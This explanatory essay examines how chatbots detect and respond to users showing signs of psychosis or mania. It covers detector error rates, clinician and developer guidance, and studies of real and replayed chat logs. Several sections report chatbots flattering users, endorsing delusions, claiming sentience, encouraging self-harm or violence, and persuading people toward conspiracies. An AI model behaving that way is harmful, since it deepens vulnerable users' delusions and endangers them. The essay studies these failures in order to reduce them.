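A long history helps only if the model can use it. The median conversation in those logs was 14 messages long, so a model that saw only the current conversation would usually miss nearly all of that history. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT better at detecting combinations of signs, such as a user feeling invincible after going without sleep. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards became less reliable in long conversations, which contain the most evidence.

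OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a partial remedy. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not psychosis, so the system is not designed to connect a user's mention of three sleepless nights on Monday with their mention of a divine mission on Thursday.

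Even a complete log, unlike a relative's account, is skewed by the chatbot's own replies, which help shape what the user writes next. Once a chatbot has told a man that he has completed a level of enlightenment, his later use of that phrase is poor evidence of what he would have believed otherwise.

### OpenAI's estimate

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI now counts more than a billion weekly users, so the same rate would give over 700,000.

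To produce the estimate, OpenAI first wrote a detailed guide to the signs of psychosis and mania and to less severe signals such as isolated delusions. Outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. An automated system then flagged conversations that seemed to fit. OpenAI calls the result an initial analysis that may "change materially". It does not report the system's precision (the share of flagged conversations that belong in the category) or its recall (the share of conversations in the category that it flags). OpenAI explains in a footnote that catching a useful share means tolerating some false alarms. The announcement does not mention any check on whether the flagged users were ill.

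OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies from its models in serious mental health situations. Experts who read the same conversation and reply agreed on whether the reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI does not give the share of replies that were undesirable, but if it was half, kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

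OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate. The test conversations it released in September 2026, announced in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), cannot supply one because the 1,215 conversations are synthetic. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* also reports that their mix of topics does not match how often those topics come up in ChatGPT. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the companies' deliberate secrecy for much of what the public does not know. Since then, in August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic to publish a dataset on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

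### Why most flags would be wrong

These emergencies are hard to detect, even for an accurate system, because they are rare. In this example, 0.07% of users are in a psychotic or manic state. A hypothetical detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

Among 100,000 users, 70 are ill, and the detector flags 63 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,930, or about 999 people. Of the about 1,062 people it flags, only 63, or about 6%, are ill.

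| Specificity | Ill users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63 | about 999 | about 6% |
| 99.9% | 63 | about 100 | about 39% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth of their number helps a great deal, but most flags are still wrong. Catching all 70 ill users instead of 63 would barely change the percentages.

Judging messages one at a time is harder still, because only 0.01% of messages show the signs. Fewer than 1% of flags from the detector with 99% specificity would then be correct, and about 8% from the one with 99.9% specificity. False flags also add up. If a healthy user sends 100 messages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is about 10%. A chatbot that judged people by a single flagged message would misjudge many of the healthy people who use it most.

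There is also something circular about the example, because the 0.07% came from a detector in the first place. The detector with 99% specificity could not have produced that figure, since it would have flagged more than 1% of all users. Unless OpenAI adjusted its count, its system must wrongly flag fewer than 0.07% of healthy users. The true prevalence depends on the system's errors:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

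If the system caught 90% of cases and never raised a false alarm, the true figure would be about 0.08%. If half its flags were false, the figure would be about 0.04%. If it raised no false alarms but caught only 30% of cases, the figure would be 0.23%. A plausible range therefore runs from about half OpenAI's estimate to three times as much, and OpenAI has not published the information needed to narrow that range.

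### How accurate are real detectors?

Sorting conversations by topic is comparatively easy. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) used OpenAI's classifications to pick out 332 mental health conversations from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing AI. Compared with human review, the method had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 100%. But a conversation about psychosis may come from a nurse or a worried sister, so one can infer little about the user from the topic. Only about three of the 332 conversations (0.9%) concerned psychosis.

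Delusional language is harder to detect, although one result appears nearly as good. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on Reddit posts, half of them candidates for delusion-related language. On posts held back for testing, it had a recall of 88% and a precision of 94%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was 93%, which implies a specificity of about 98%. If it performed equally well on ChatGPT users at a prevalence of 0.07%, about 3% of its flags would be right. Even the test scores are probably too high. The labels came from the forums where the posts appeared, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise forums, and people who read a sample of the posts agreed with the labels only 80% of the time.

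*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a language model reads each message with the three before it and flags apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes, stories and figures of speech. Measured against the majority view of three human raters, the model caught 80% of the user messages that endorsed a delusion, but a third of the messages it flagged were false alarms. That share would almost certainly be higher among ordinary users, because fewer of their messages endorse delusions.

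The human raters reached a kappa of only 0.53 on users' messages, close to the average of 0.52 that Bell and colleagues found when psychiatrists judged whether a delusion was bizarre. The similarity is not surprising, because both tasks largely involve judging how impossible a claim is.

Chen and colleagues used audio diaries from 231 people across the United States who were known to have at least moderate persecutory thoughts. The participants had recorded the diaries on their phones over 30 days. The team chose one diary per person, kept the 136 that were long enough, and set 14 aside for development. Three language models read transcripts of the remaining 122 and decided by majority vote whether each contained delusional content. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.872 for detecting delusional content and 0.779 for naming the type of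 delusion.

Human raters judged that about half of the 122 diaries contained delusional content, so a detector that flagged every diary would score about 0.68. The models scored higher, but the study cannot show how they would perform where only one person in 1,400 is ill. The human labels were also uncertain, because the two licensed clinical psychologists who read the transcripts separately agreed on whether one contained delusional content in 61.8% of cases. A third expert settled the rest.

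They did even worse at judging how strong an emotion was, agreeing in only 29% of the 31 transcripts where both found one. Raters in the French PSYRATS study, however, agreed almost perfectly about delusions, including how distressing they were. The measures differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a transcript loses much of what a listener would notice.

One diary in Chen and colleagues' study shows how much the label depends on the definition of delusion. The speaker felt that people were searching for him online to find things to use against him, but added that it took him a while to realise how irrational such thoughts were. The psychologists labelled this persecutory. One model rejected the label on the grounds that the speaker's doubt ruled out a fixed conviction. Girgis, who reserves the word "delusion" for complete certainty, would presumably agree. A second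 model had initially chosen the psychologists' label, but dropped it within one turn when the researchers had the two models debate. On the 31 diaries where these two models had initially disagreed about the type of delusion, debate lowered the score for detecting delusional content to 0.667, below either model's score alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy between the models.

Better instructions helped more than debate. When the researchers added definitions, examples and rules about what not to label, the models' precision in naming types of delusion rose from 0.52–0.60 to 0.67–0.75, with little loss of recall. This suggests that some false alarms come from vague instructions and are fairly easy to remove. The rest are harder to remove, since the experts also disagreed about many of these texts.

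### From one message to several signs

A chatbot does not have to treat every user as an average one. A convenient way to calculate the effect of new evidence is to use odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among ill people than among others. A flag from the detector with 99% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 90, because it occurs in 90% of ill users and 1% of the others. A prevalence of 0.07% means odds of about 1 to 1,428. Multiplying these odds by 90 gives 90 to 1,428, a probability of about 6%, as before.

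A particular message can be much stronger or weaker evidence than an average flag. The ratios below are guesses for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Assumed likelihood ratio | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|
| None (an average weekly user) | | 0.07% |
| "God spoke to me last night" | 5 | 0.35% |
| "The newscasters on TV can read my thoughts" | 500 | 26% |
| The newscasters, in what the user says is a short story | 500 × 1/50 | 0.7% |
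| The newscasters, and five hours' sleep in six nights | 500 × 10 | 78% |
| The newscasters, the lost sleep, and no longer going to work | 500 × 10 × 2 | 88% |

The message about God gets a low ratio because many healthy believers would say the same. A brief remark about a short story almost cancels the evidence from the newscasters. The user could be lying about the story or could have come to believe it, so the remark's ratio is small but not zero.

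Multiplying ratios in this way is safe only if each sign adds new information. Giving up work might deserve a ratio of 5 on its own, but the table uses 2 because the chatbot already knows that the person has hardly slept for a week, and exhaustion alone may keep them home. Ignoring such overlaps can make a chatbot far too certain. If it counted ten messages repeating the same claim about newscasters as ten separate pieces of evidence, its estimate would soon approach 100%.

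These figures also do not measure whether the claim is true. A user who is ill could still have a tracker in the car. Healthy people often believe in trackers that exist, so if a mechanic found one, the probability of illness would fall, but not to zero.

### How sure does a chatbot need to be?

A probability of 26% does not by itself settle what to do. That depends on the cost of each mistake. Call the probability of illness p. If the chatbot replies cautiously and the user is well, it has made a false positive, at a cost of F. If it replies as usual and the user is ill, it has made a false negative, at a cost of N. On average, caution costs (1 − p) × F, and carrying on as usual costs p × N. Caution is therefore better when p × N is greater than (1 − p) × F, or, after rearranging, when:

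p > F / (F + N)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false negative is 99 times worse, it is 1%. Suppose that a missed case costs 100 units of harm, and that each of the following replies would prevent all of it:

| Reply | Cost if the user is well | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how the user has been sleeping | 1 | about 1% |
| Suggest seeing a doctor | 10 | about 9% |
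| Refuse to continue, or alert someone | 400 | 80% |

A question about sleep takes a healthy user a few seconds to answer, but the same user could lose privacy or a job if a company wrongly alerted someone. Asking about sleep is therefore justified at a much lower probability of illness than alerting someone is. Given the numbers above, the message about the newscasters justifies both asking about sleep and suggesting a doctor, while the message about God justifies neither.

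A mild reply also depends less on getting the guesses right. Suppose the likelihood ratio for the newscasters is 100 instead of 500. The message alone then gives a probability of about 7%, which is still well above the threshold for asking about sleep. With all three signs, the probability drops from 88% to 58%, which no longer justifies refusing or alerting someone. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth, so a developer has good reason not to let a drastic response depend on it.

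N, the harm from a missed case, should include only harm that the reply would prevent. A hotline number prevents nothing if a frightened man ignores it, and an abrupt refusal might send him to a different chatbot. The less good a reply does for someone who is ill, the higher its threshold should be. The harm to people who are well is at least as hard to measure, and it is partly a value judgement, since people differ over how insulting it is for a machine to question their sanity.

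Some replies avoid much of this difficulty because they are good whether or not the user is ill. If a reply has no downside for a healthy person, F is zero and so is the threshold, and the chatbot can give it without estimating the probability of illness. ChatGPT gave such a reply when it advised Shah and Morrin's patient to get some sleep, which was sensible whether he was manic or merely excited. But the assurance that he was "not lost in delusion" was appropriate only if he was well.

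The chatbot can also ask for missing context, though current models are not very good at this. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's own tests on MentalHealthBench found that models had improved but still struggled to ask for the right context and to match their response to the urgency of a situation. OpenAI used one of its own models to grade the answers, so the scores are not an independent clinical check. The reported weaknesses are easier to believe than the reported improvement, though, because OpenAI has an interest in its models looking good.

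Sometimes no reply suits both a true belief and a delusion. If the man who suspects a tracker asks for help with a letter accusing his manager of a crime, a good letter would help him if he is right, but he could lose his job over it if he is wrong. A chatbot can suggest having the car inspected first, but if he says that a mechanic has already found nothing and must be involved, the chatbot still has to decide whether to write the letter.

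## What do clinicians and developers say the reply should be?

A therapist whose patient says that newscasters can read his thoughts knows far more about him than a chatbot would, but she still has to answer him. She is trained to avoid both collusion, which means treating a patient's delusion as true, and head-on confrontation, which means telling him he is wrong and arguing until he gives in.

A therapist can collude with a delusion without saying she agrees. If she asks a patient which newscaster reads his thoughts most clearly, she has already accepted that one of them does. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, call collusion clinically inappropriate and describe psychological treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation. They think chatbots tend to supply only the support. The failures they list include inviting someone to elaborate on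 an improbable belief, as the newscaster question does.

It matters that the challenge is gentle, because someone with a delusion has usually heard the obvious objections from his family. If the therapist repeats them, he may just go over his evidence again or decide that she is part of the plot. Milton, Patwa and Hafner compared confrontation with belief modification, the gentler approach, in a small group of patients in *Confrontation vs. belief modification in persistently deluded patients* (1978), and belief modification did better. The study is too small and too old to prove much. But a patient who feels that nobody believes him can stop coming to sessions, and a chatbot user can leave even more easily.

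### The middle course

Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis (CBTp) tries to avoid both mistakes. With the man who fears the newscasters, it might go like this:

1. The therapist acknowledges the feeling. "That sounds frightening" is true whether or not anyone is reading his thoughts.
2. She asks how he reached the belief. Perhaps he was worrying about his rent one evening when the newsreader mentioned rising rents.
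3. They look for other explanations together. Rents are often in the news, and he may not notice the evenings when nothing matches.
4. They test the explanations. He could write down ten thoughts before the bulletin and count how many come up.

In the last step, some of the ten will match by chance, so they should agree beforehand on what counts as a match and how many to expect. The method also allows for the possibility that the patient is right, as he might be about a tracker in his car.

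Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis helps, but on average not by much. *Cognitive–behavioural therapy for the symptoms of schizophrenia* (Jauhar, McKenna and colleagues, 2014) pooled 33 studies of positive symptoms, mainly delusions and hallucinations. The average benefit was 0.25 standard deviations, which puts the typical treated patient ahead of about 60% of the comparison group. In studies whose assessors did not know who had received the therapy, the benefit was only 0.08 standard deviations, which puts that patient ahead of about 53%. *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect on delusions?* (Mehl, Werner and Lincoln, 2015) examined delusions alone and found an advantage of 0.27 standard deviations over usual care, but no clear advantage over other psychological treatments.

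A newer and more specialised therapy did much better. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme) with befriending*. They randomly assigned 130 patients with persistent persecutory delusions to about six months of either the therapy or befriending, in which a therapist offers friendly conversation. Conviction in the delusions fell 0.86 standard deviations further with the therapy than with befriending. The programme works on sleep, worry and self-confidence, and helps patients learn from experience that they are safe. Debating the belief is only a small part of it. This is one trial, run by the team that developed the therapy, but the comparison is informative because a well-behaved chatbot offers roughly what befriending does, which is kind and attentive company.

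All these figures come from trained therapists who saw diagnosed patients over weeks or months. They are not estimates of what a chatbot would achieve by asking one of the therapists' questions in a single reply.

### OpenAI's three examples

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. On 27 October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, the company extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. The section, now headed "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania", tells the model to affirm the user's emotional experience "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. "Ungrounded" is more useful here than "false" because a chatbot can often see that someone has given no good reason for a belief even when it cannot check whether the belief is true.

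OpenAI illustrates the rule with three messages. In one, the user writes only that the newscasters on TV can read his thoughts. The approved reply acknowledges that he seems to have noticed a strong link, adds that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks whether he has ever had a thought that the newscasters did not mention. This reply is close to the second and third steps of the therapist's method. The forbidden reply calls the idea perfectly sensible and asks whether it happens more on certain channels.

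In another example, a user says that newscasters are speaking directly to him and reading his exact thoughts. He says it is starting to stress him out and asks why they may be targeting him. The approved reply sympathises but gives no reasons. It describes the experience as a possible symptom of stress, suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts, and gives crisis numbers in case he feels unsafe. The forbidden reply invents hidden microphones, cameras and satellites. OpenAI marks a third reply, which reuses the earlier one about coincidences, as having "minor issues" because it ignores his distress.

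In the last example, the user feels incredible after two nights without sleep, senses that universal truths are near, and wants the cheapest direct flights to Iceland tomorrow, to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". In the approved reply, the model notes his energy, points out that he has slept very little and may be making a big decision on impulse, and encourages him to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one. It lists no flights. In the forbidden reply, the model cheers him on and lists the flights.

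### What changes the reply

OpenAI attributes the difference between the two newscaster replies to distress. But the second user also asks for material that would reinforce the delusion, and he thinks the newscasters are targeting him in particular. Listing reasons for the targeting would be a bad idea even if he were calm. The examples therefore don't show how the model should answer a calm user who asks for the same list, although the general rule against escalating ungrounded beliefs probably covers him.

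Distress is also an unreliable signal for when to suggest help. In the Iceland example, the user reports no distress, but the model is still meant to encourage him to see a professional because he has not slept and is about to act on his idea. Feeling marvellous after two nights awake is itself a warning sign, since most people would feel terrible.

That makes the mildness of the first newscaster reply harder to defend. On the illustrative figures in the previous section, the newscaster message alone justifies asking about sleep and suggesting a doctor, but OpenAI's approved reply does neither. It might lead to such a question later, once the user has answered, but he may not write again. One short question about sleep would help tell him apart from the traveller to Iceland.

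The forbidden reply in the Iceland example both encourages the user and lists flights, so it is unclear whether the model could list the flights soberly, mention his lack of sleep and recommend a refundable fare. Withholding the flights slows him down only until he opens a travel website. But a list with prices makes it very easy to buy a ticket while he is in that state, and a short delay may be enough for him to fall asleep or for a friend to notice. The approved reply ignores his request, and it would be more honest if it also told him that the model was not going to search for flights for now.

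In another section of the document, on supporting users in mental health discussions, OpenAI tells the model not to diagnose, not to recommend particular treatments or medication, and never to change the subject or quit the conversation. These limits apply in all three cases. The model may still mention possibilities. In a neighbouring example about dizziness, it may explain common causes but may not tell the user that he has one of them. By the same standard, the model could tell the second newscaster user that experiences like his sometimes occur in psychosis, which would be more informative than mentioning stress alone. It might also frighten him, which is presumably why OpenAI chose the softer word.

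OpenAI has updated the document at least twice since. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December. According to OpenAI's summary, the August 2026 update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither summary lists a change to the rule on delusions or its three examples. The clarification about premises is still relevant to the approved reply to the distressed user. In that reply, the model says it cannot tell him "why the newscasters would be singling you out", which sounds as though they might be doing so for some unknown reason. "I don't think they can do that" would deal with the premise more clearly.

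### A flat denial from the same company

OpenAI published a much blunter model reply in its announcement of improvements to ChatGPT, on the same day it added the rule. In the example, a user who has already sent many messages writes that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs for help. ChatGPT answers that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts, and that his thoughts are "100%" his own.

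The rest of the reply is gentle. It guides him through slow breathing and naming things he can see, touch and hear. It also lists people he could talk to, gives a crisis number, and ends by asking what frightens him most. The reply denies only what general knowledge rules out. It does not claim that he saw nothing in the sky, because the model cannot check that.

A therapist might worry that the denial amounts to confrontation. But Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist, also corrects patients plainly when he tells them that television is a one-way medium. One clear statement from someone who stays to listen is very different from an argument. A terrified person may find it a relief, or may equally conclude that the chatbot is working with the aircraft. The announcement does not report how any user reacted to such a reply.

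The reply is weaker where it reassures him that his experience doesn't mean he is "crazy" but that he is paying very close attention. This is meant to spare him shame, but someone who believes aircraft are following him could take it as praise for his vigilance and watch the sky even more closely, which would be bad for him.

### Anthropic's instructions

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chatbot Claude, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, in *System Prompts*. The August 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.1 covered users who may, without realising it, be showing signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of contact with reality. Anthropic instructed Claude to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved and to share its concerns openly, without sugar-coating them or treating the person like a child. Claude could also suggest speaking to a professional or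 someone the person trusted. It was to stay alert for a growing detachment from reality in conversations that began harmlessly.

By November 2025, in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had dropped the words about sugar-coating and added that reasonable disagreement with Claude is not a sign of detachment from reality. The addition protects people whose beliefs are merely unusual. Without it, a model could treat someone's refusal to accept its corrections as a symptom, and each further objection as more evidence of illness.

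Anthropic revises the prompt regularly, so later versions may differ from this late 2025 wording. The published prompt applies to Anthropic's website and mobile apps, but not to other companies' products that use the same model through its programming interface. It may also be incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about its rules for ending conversations, which were missing from the published prompt. According to Claude's answer, they were in a separate block that Anthropic adds for particular features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Willison concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished.

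Anthropic differs most from OpenAI in instructing its model to share concerns openly. A model that followed this instruction would tell the man with the newscasters that it was worried about him and why, whereas OpenAI's approved reply to his calm message only hints that the pattern could be coincidence. Openness is useful to someone in a first episode, who may never have heard that his experience has a name and a treatment, but it also does more harm if the chatbot is wrong about him. In a post on its website about protecting users' well-being, Anthropic also calls sycophancy an especially important concern when users seem disconnected from reality.

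### Girgis's ideal reply

Girgis, the Columbia psychiatrist who places the boundary of delusion at complete certainty, agreed with his National Academy of Medicine interviewer that the chatbot should shut down the conversation and direct the person to help. He suggested it say something like "It's really hard for me to confirm some of these things", then advise the person to seek help and give some numbers to call.

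"Hard to confirm" is an accurate reply to someone who says God spoke to him last night. It is too weak for the claim about the newscasters, and a frightened man might take it to mean "possibly true". But it is very unlikely to encourage anyone much, and it is far better than the replies that worry Girgis, such as agreeing with a user who says he is the Messiah.

He favors shutting down the conversation because he thinks each exchange can raise a person's conviction, so fewer exchanges should mean less harm. His main advice to clinicians is likewise to get the patient to spend less time with the chatbot. But a clinician who asks for this can see the patient again next week, while a chatbot that ends the conversation loses its only chance to ask about sleep or safety, and the user can open a different one. A sensible compromise would be for the chatbot to stop discussing the newscasters but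 stay available to talk about how the user is feeling and whom he could call.

### One message, several replies

Carlbring and Andersson's proposals fall between the others. They want software that detects signs of psychosis and switches the chatbot into a safety mode with a different tone and content. In that mode, the chatbot would recognise the user's emotion, offer a neutral alternative to the belief, suggest a brief grounding exercise and encourage contact with other people. They would also remove cues that make a chatbot seem sentient or seem to have special knowledge of the user, since the user could work them into a delusion. In clinical products, trained staff would take over worrying conversations.

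The table applies each approach to the newscasters, except in the last row, which shows the reply OpenAI wrote for the man who feared aircraft.

| Approach | What happens to the claim | Referral to help | Does the conversation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBTp therapist | Patient and therapist examine and test it | The patient is already in treatment | Yes, for months |
| OpenAI, calm user | Suggests coincidence and asks for counterexamples | None | Yes |
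| OpenAI, distressed user | Gives no reasons and mentions stress | Clinician or trusted person, plus crisis numbers | Yes |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Does not reinforce it and states concern openly | Optional | Yes |
| Girgis | Calls it hard to confirm | Always | Apparently not |
| Carlbring and Andersson | Offers a neutral alternative | Yes, especially if the user seems to lack insight | Yes, in a safety mode |
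| OpenAI, aircraft | Denies it outright | Professional, friend or doctor, plus a crisis number | Yes |

The clinicians and developers all say the reply should not collude with a delusion. They disagree about how plainly to contradict the claim, whether a calm user needs a referral, and whether to go on talking. Better drafting cannot remove some of this disagreement, because clinicians themselves differ. Those who rated OpenAI's replies disagreed about roughly one in four. There is also very little direct evidence about which reply works best. The therapy trials tested whole courses of treatment, and OpenAI's ratings measured experts' opinions of the replies, which may have little to do with whether users felt better, slept or saw a doctor.

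When the user mentions only the newscaster, the best reply would probably combine parts of several approaches. It could say that people on television have no way to read thoughts, acknowledge that the experience can feel very real, and ask how he has been sleeping and whether it worries him. If he then mentions fear or sleepless nights, there is a strong case for telling him openly that he should see a doctor.

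### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Some of the best evidence for contradicting people comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to change the participant's mind, then responded to that evidence over three rounds of messages. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

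Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who started at 80 would typically end at about 64. The effect was undiminished two months later and appeared even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated a sample of the model's claims and found almost all true. About a quarter of participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards believing their theory.

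Follow-up studies suggest that the effect came mostly from the facts. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations stopped working when the model could not use evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* that the effect did not depend on people knowing they were talking to a machine. But the teams overlap, so these are not independent replications. Participants were also survey volunteers who rated their own beliefs. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, although that is a less convincing explanation for a difference that lasted two months.

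The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that people were unsure about. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. People rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced how much it raised belief. That instruction could also help against AI-associated delusions, though it would help less when a chatbot flatters someone without making factual claims.

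There is reason to doubt that the 20% reduction would carry over to delusions. A model can draw on a large public record when it responds to a popular conspiracy theory. If someone thinks the moon landings were fake, it can explain the shadows in the photographs. But if a man believes a newscaster read his mind during last night's news, the model has no record of what he was thinking. It can tell him that no known technology would make this possible, but he has probably thought of that and may reply that the technology is secret.

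The beliefs also differ in how closely they are tied to personal experience. Most conspiracy theories are about governments or companies, and a believer can give one up without reinterpreting his own experience. A man with a delusion of reference, the belief that ordinary events carry messages meant for him, may have heard the newscaster answer his thoughts. A better argument does not take away that experience, and he may have slept too little to follow the argument.

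Finally, the researchers selected people for believing a conspiracy theory, not for having a psychotic illness, so the average reveals little about the few participants who may have been ill. Supplying contrary evidence should also work less well against delusions, which by definition resist it. It may not fail entirely, because conviction does waver in some patients, and treatment in the Feeling Safe trial lowered it considerably. But that treatment consisted of months of help with sleep, worry and feeling safe, rather than the three rounds of facts given to the conspiracy believers.

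## What do chatbots do when users state such beliefs?

In the real conversations that researchers have studied, chatbots mostly went along with users' delusions and often added to them. In tests, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic do this much less, while several recent models from other companies still do it often. But nearly all the users in these tests are unwell, so a model that treated every strange belief as an illness could score very well on most of them.

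### Conversations with 19 users

The main evidence from real conversations is still *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore of Stanford University and his colleagues. They analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users who had come to harm. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. The team defined 28 codes, each for one thing a message might do, such as endorse a delusion or express romantic interest. A language model then read each message with the three before it and rated how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10.

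The team checked the model against human raters on 560 messages. Kappa averaged 0.57 between the model and the human majority and 0.61 among the humans, but it varied widely between codes. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own abilities, kappa was only 0.08, so the counts for that code are very unreliable.

Measured this way, 15.5% of users' messages expressed delusional thinking. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One reply described an idea as the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy as more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another.

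Romance and claims of sentience tended to appear together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The chatbot's romantic replies may not be the reason, since someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot would probably write more anyway.

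The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressed thoughts of violence. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of the suicide and self-harm messages, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in response to 9.9%. They discouraged violence in response to only 16.7% of the violent messages. The paper mostly says that they encouraged violence in a third of cases, but one passage gives 17%, which may be the figure for discouraging violence, reported by mistake.

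### Giving the same conversations to newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, so these logs are weak evidence about current ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests newer models on parts of the logs. It uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each from the logs of 18 of these users. Each model receives the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The researchers score that reply and discard it, then continue from the original conversation, so every model gets the same history. They used another language model, GPT-5.1, to judge the replies for 16 of the earlier codes.

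The table gives the share of replies that showed two of these behaviours. Each column uses its own set of stretches.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
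| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |

Comparison with the first row makes the newer models look better than they are. The researchers picked these stretches because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, and even GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same messages again. The replayed GPT-4o is a fairer baseline. Compared with it, GPT-5.4 still did far better, while Grok 4.20 did worse. Selection may not explain the whole gap between the first two rows, because, as Moore and colleagues point out, the original products may have had system prompts and memories of earlier conversations that the replay lacks. The test may therefore underestimate how badly real chatbots behave.

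Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, shows why a low rate of endorsement is not enough. It rarely endorsed a delusion, but it also hardly ever discouraged self-harm. (Not every message in those stretches called for that, so even an ideal model might score below 100%.)

Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 endorsed delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made no clear difference. In its visible reasoning, the larger Qwen model often classed the conversation as creative writing or role-play and treated this as grounds to continue, although these users were not writing fiction. This suggests one way that reasoning can fail. A chatbot should allow for fiction, but it needs some sign that the user is writing it.

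### More conversation can help or hurt

When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an extra 350 messages from the earlier conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis, an extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for the delusional content in the chatbot's earlier replies, so copying those replies does not fully explain the increase.

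Earlier tests could not detect this because they were short and used invented users. One of the first was *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025), a fully simulated benchmark in which many models of the time confirmed delusions. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark's three scores: whether the reply confirms the delusion, whether it enables harm, and whether it directs the user to help.

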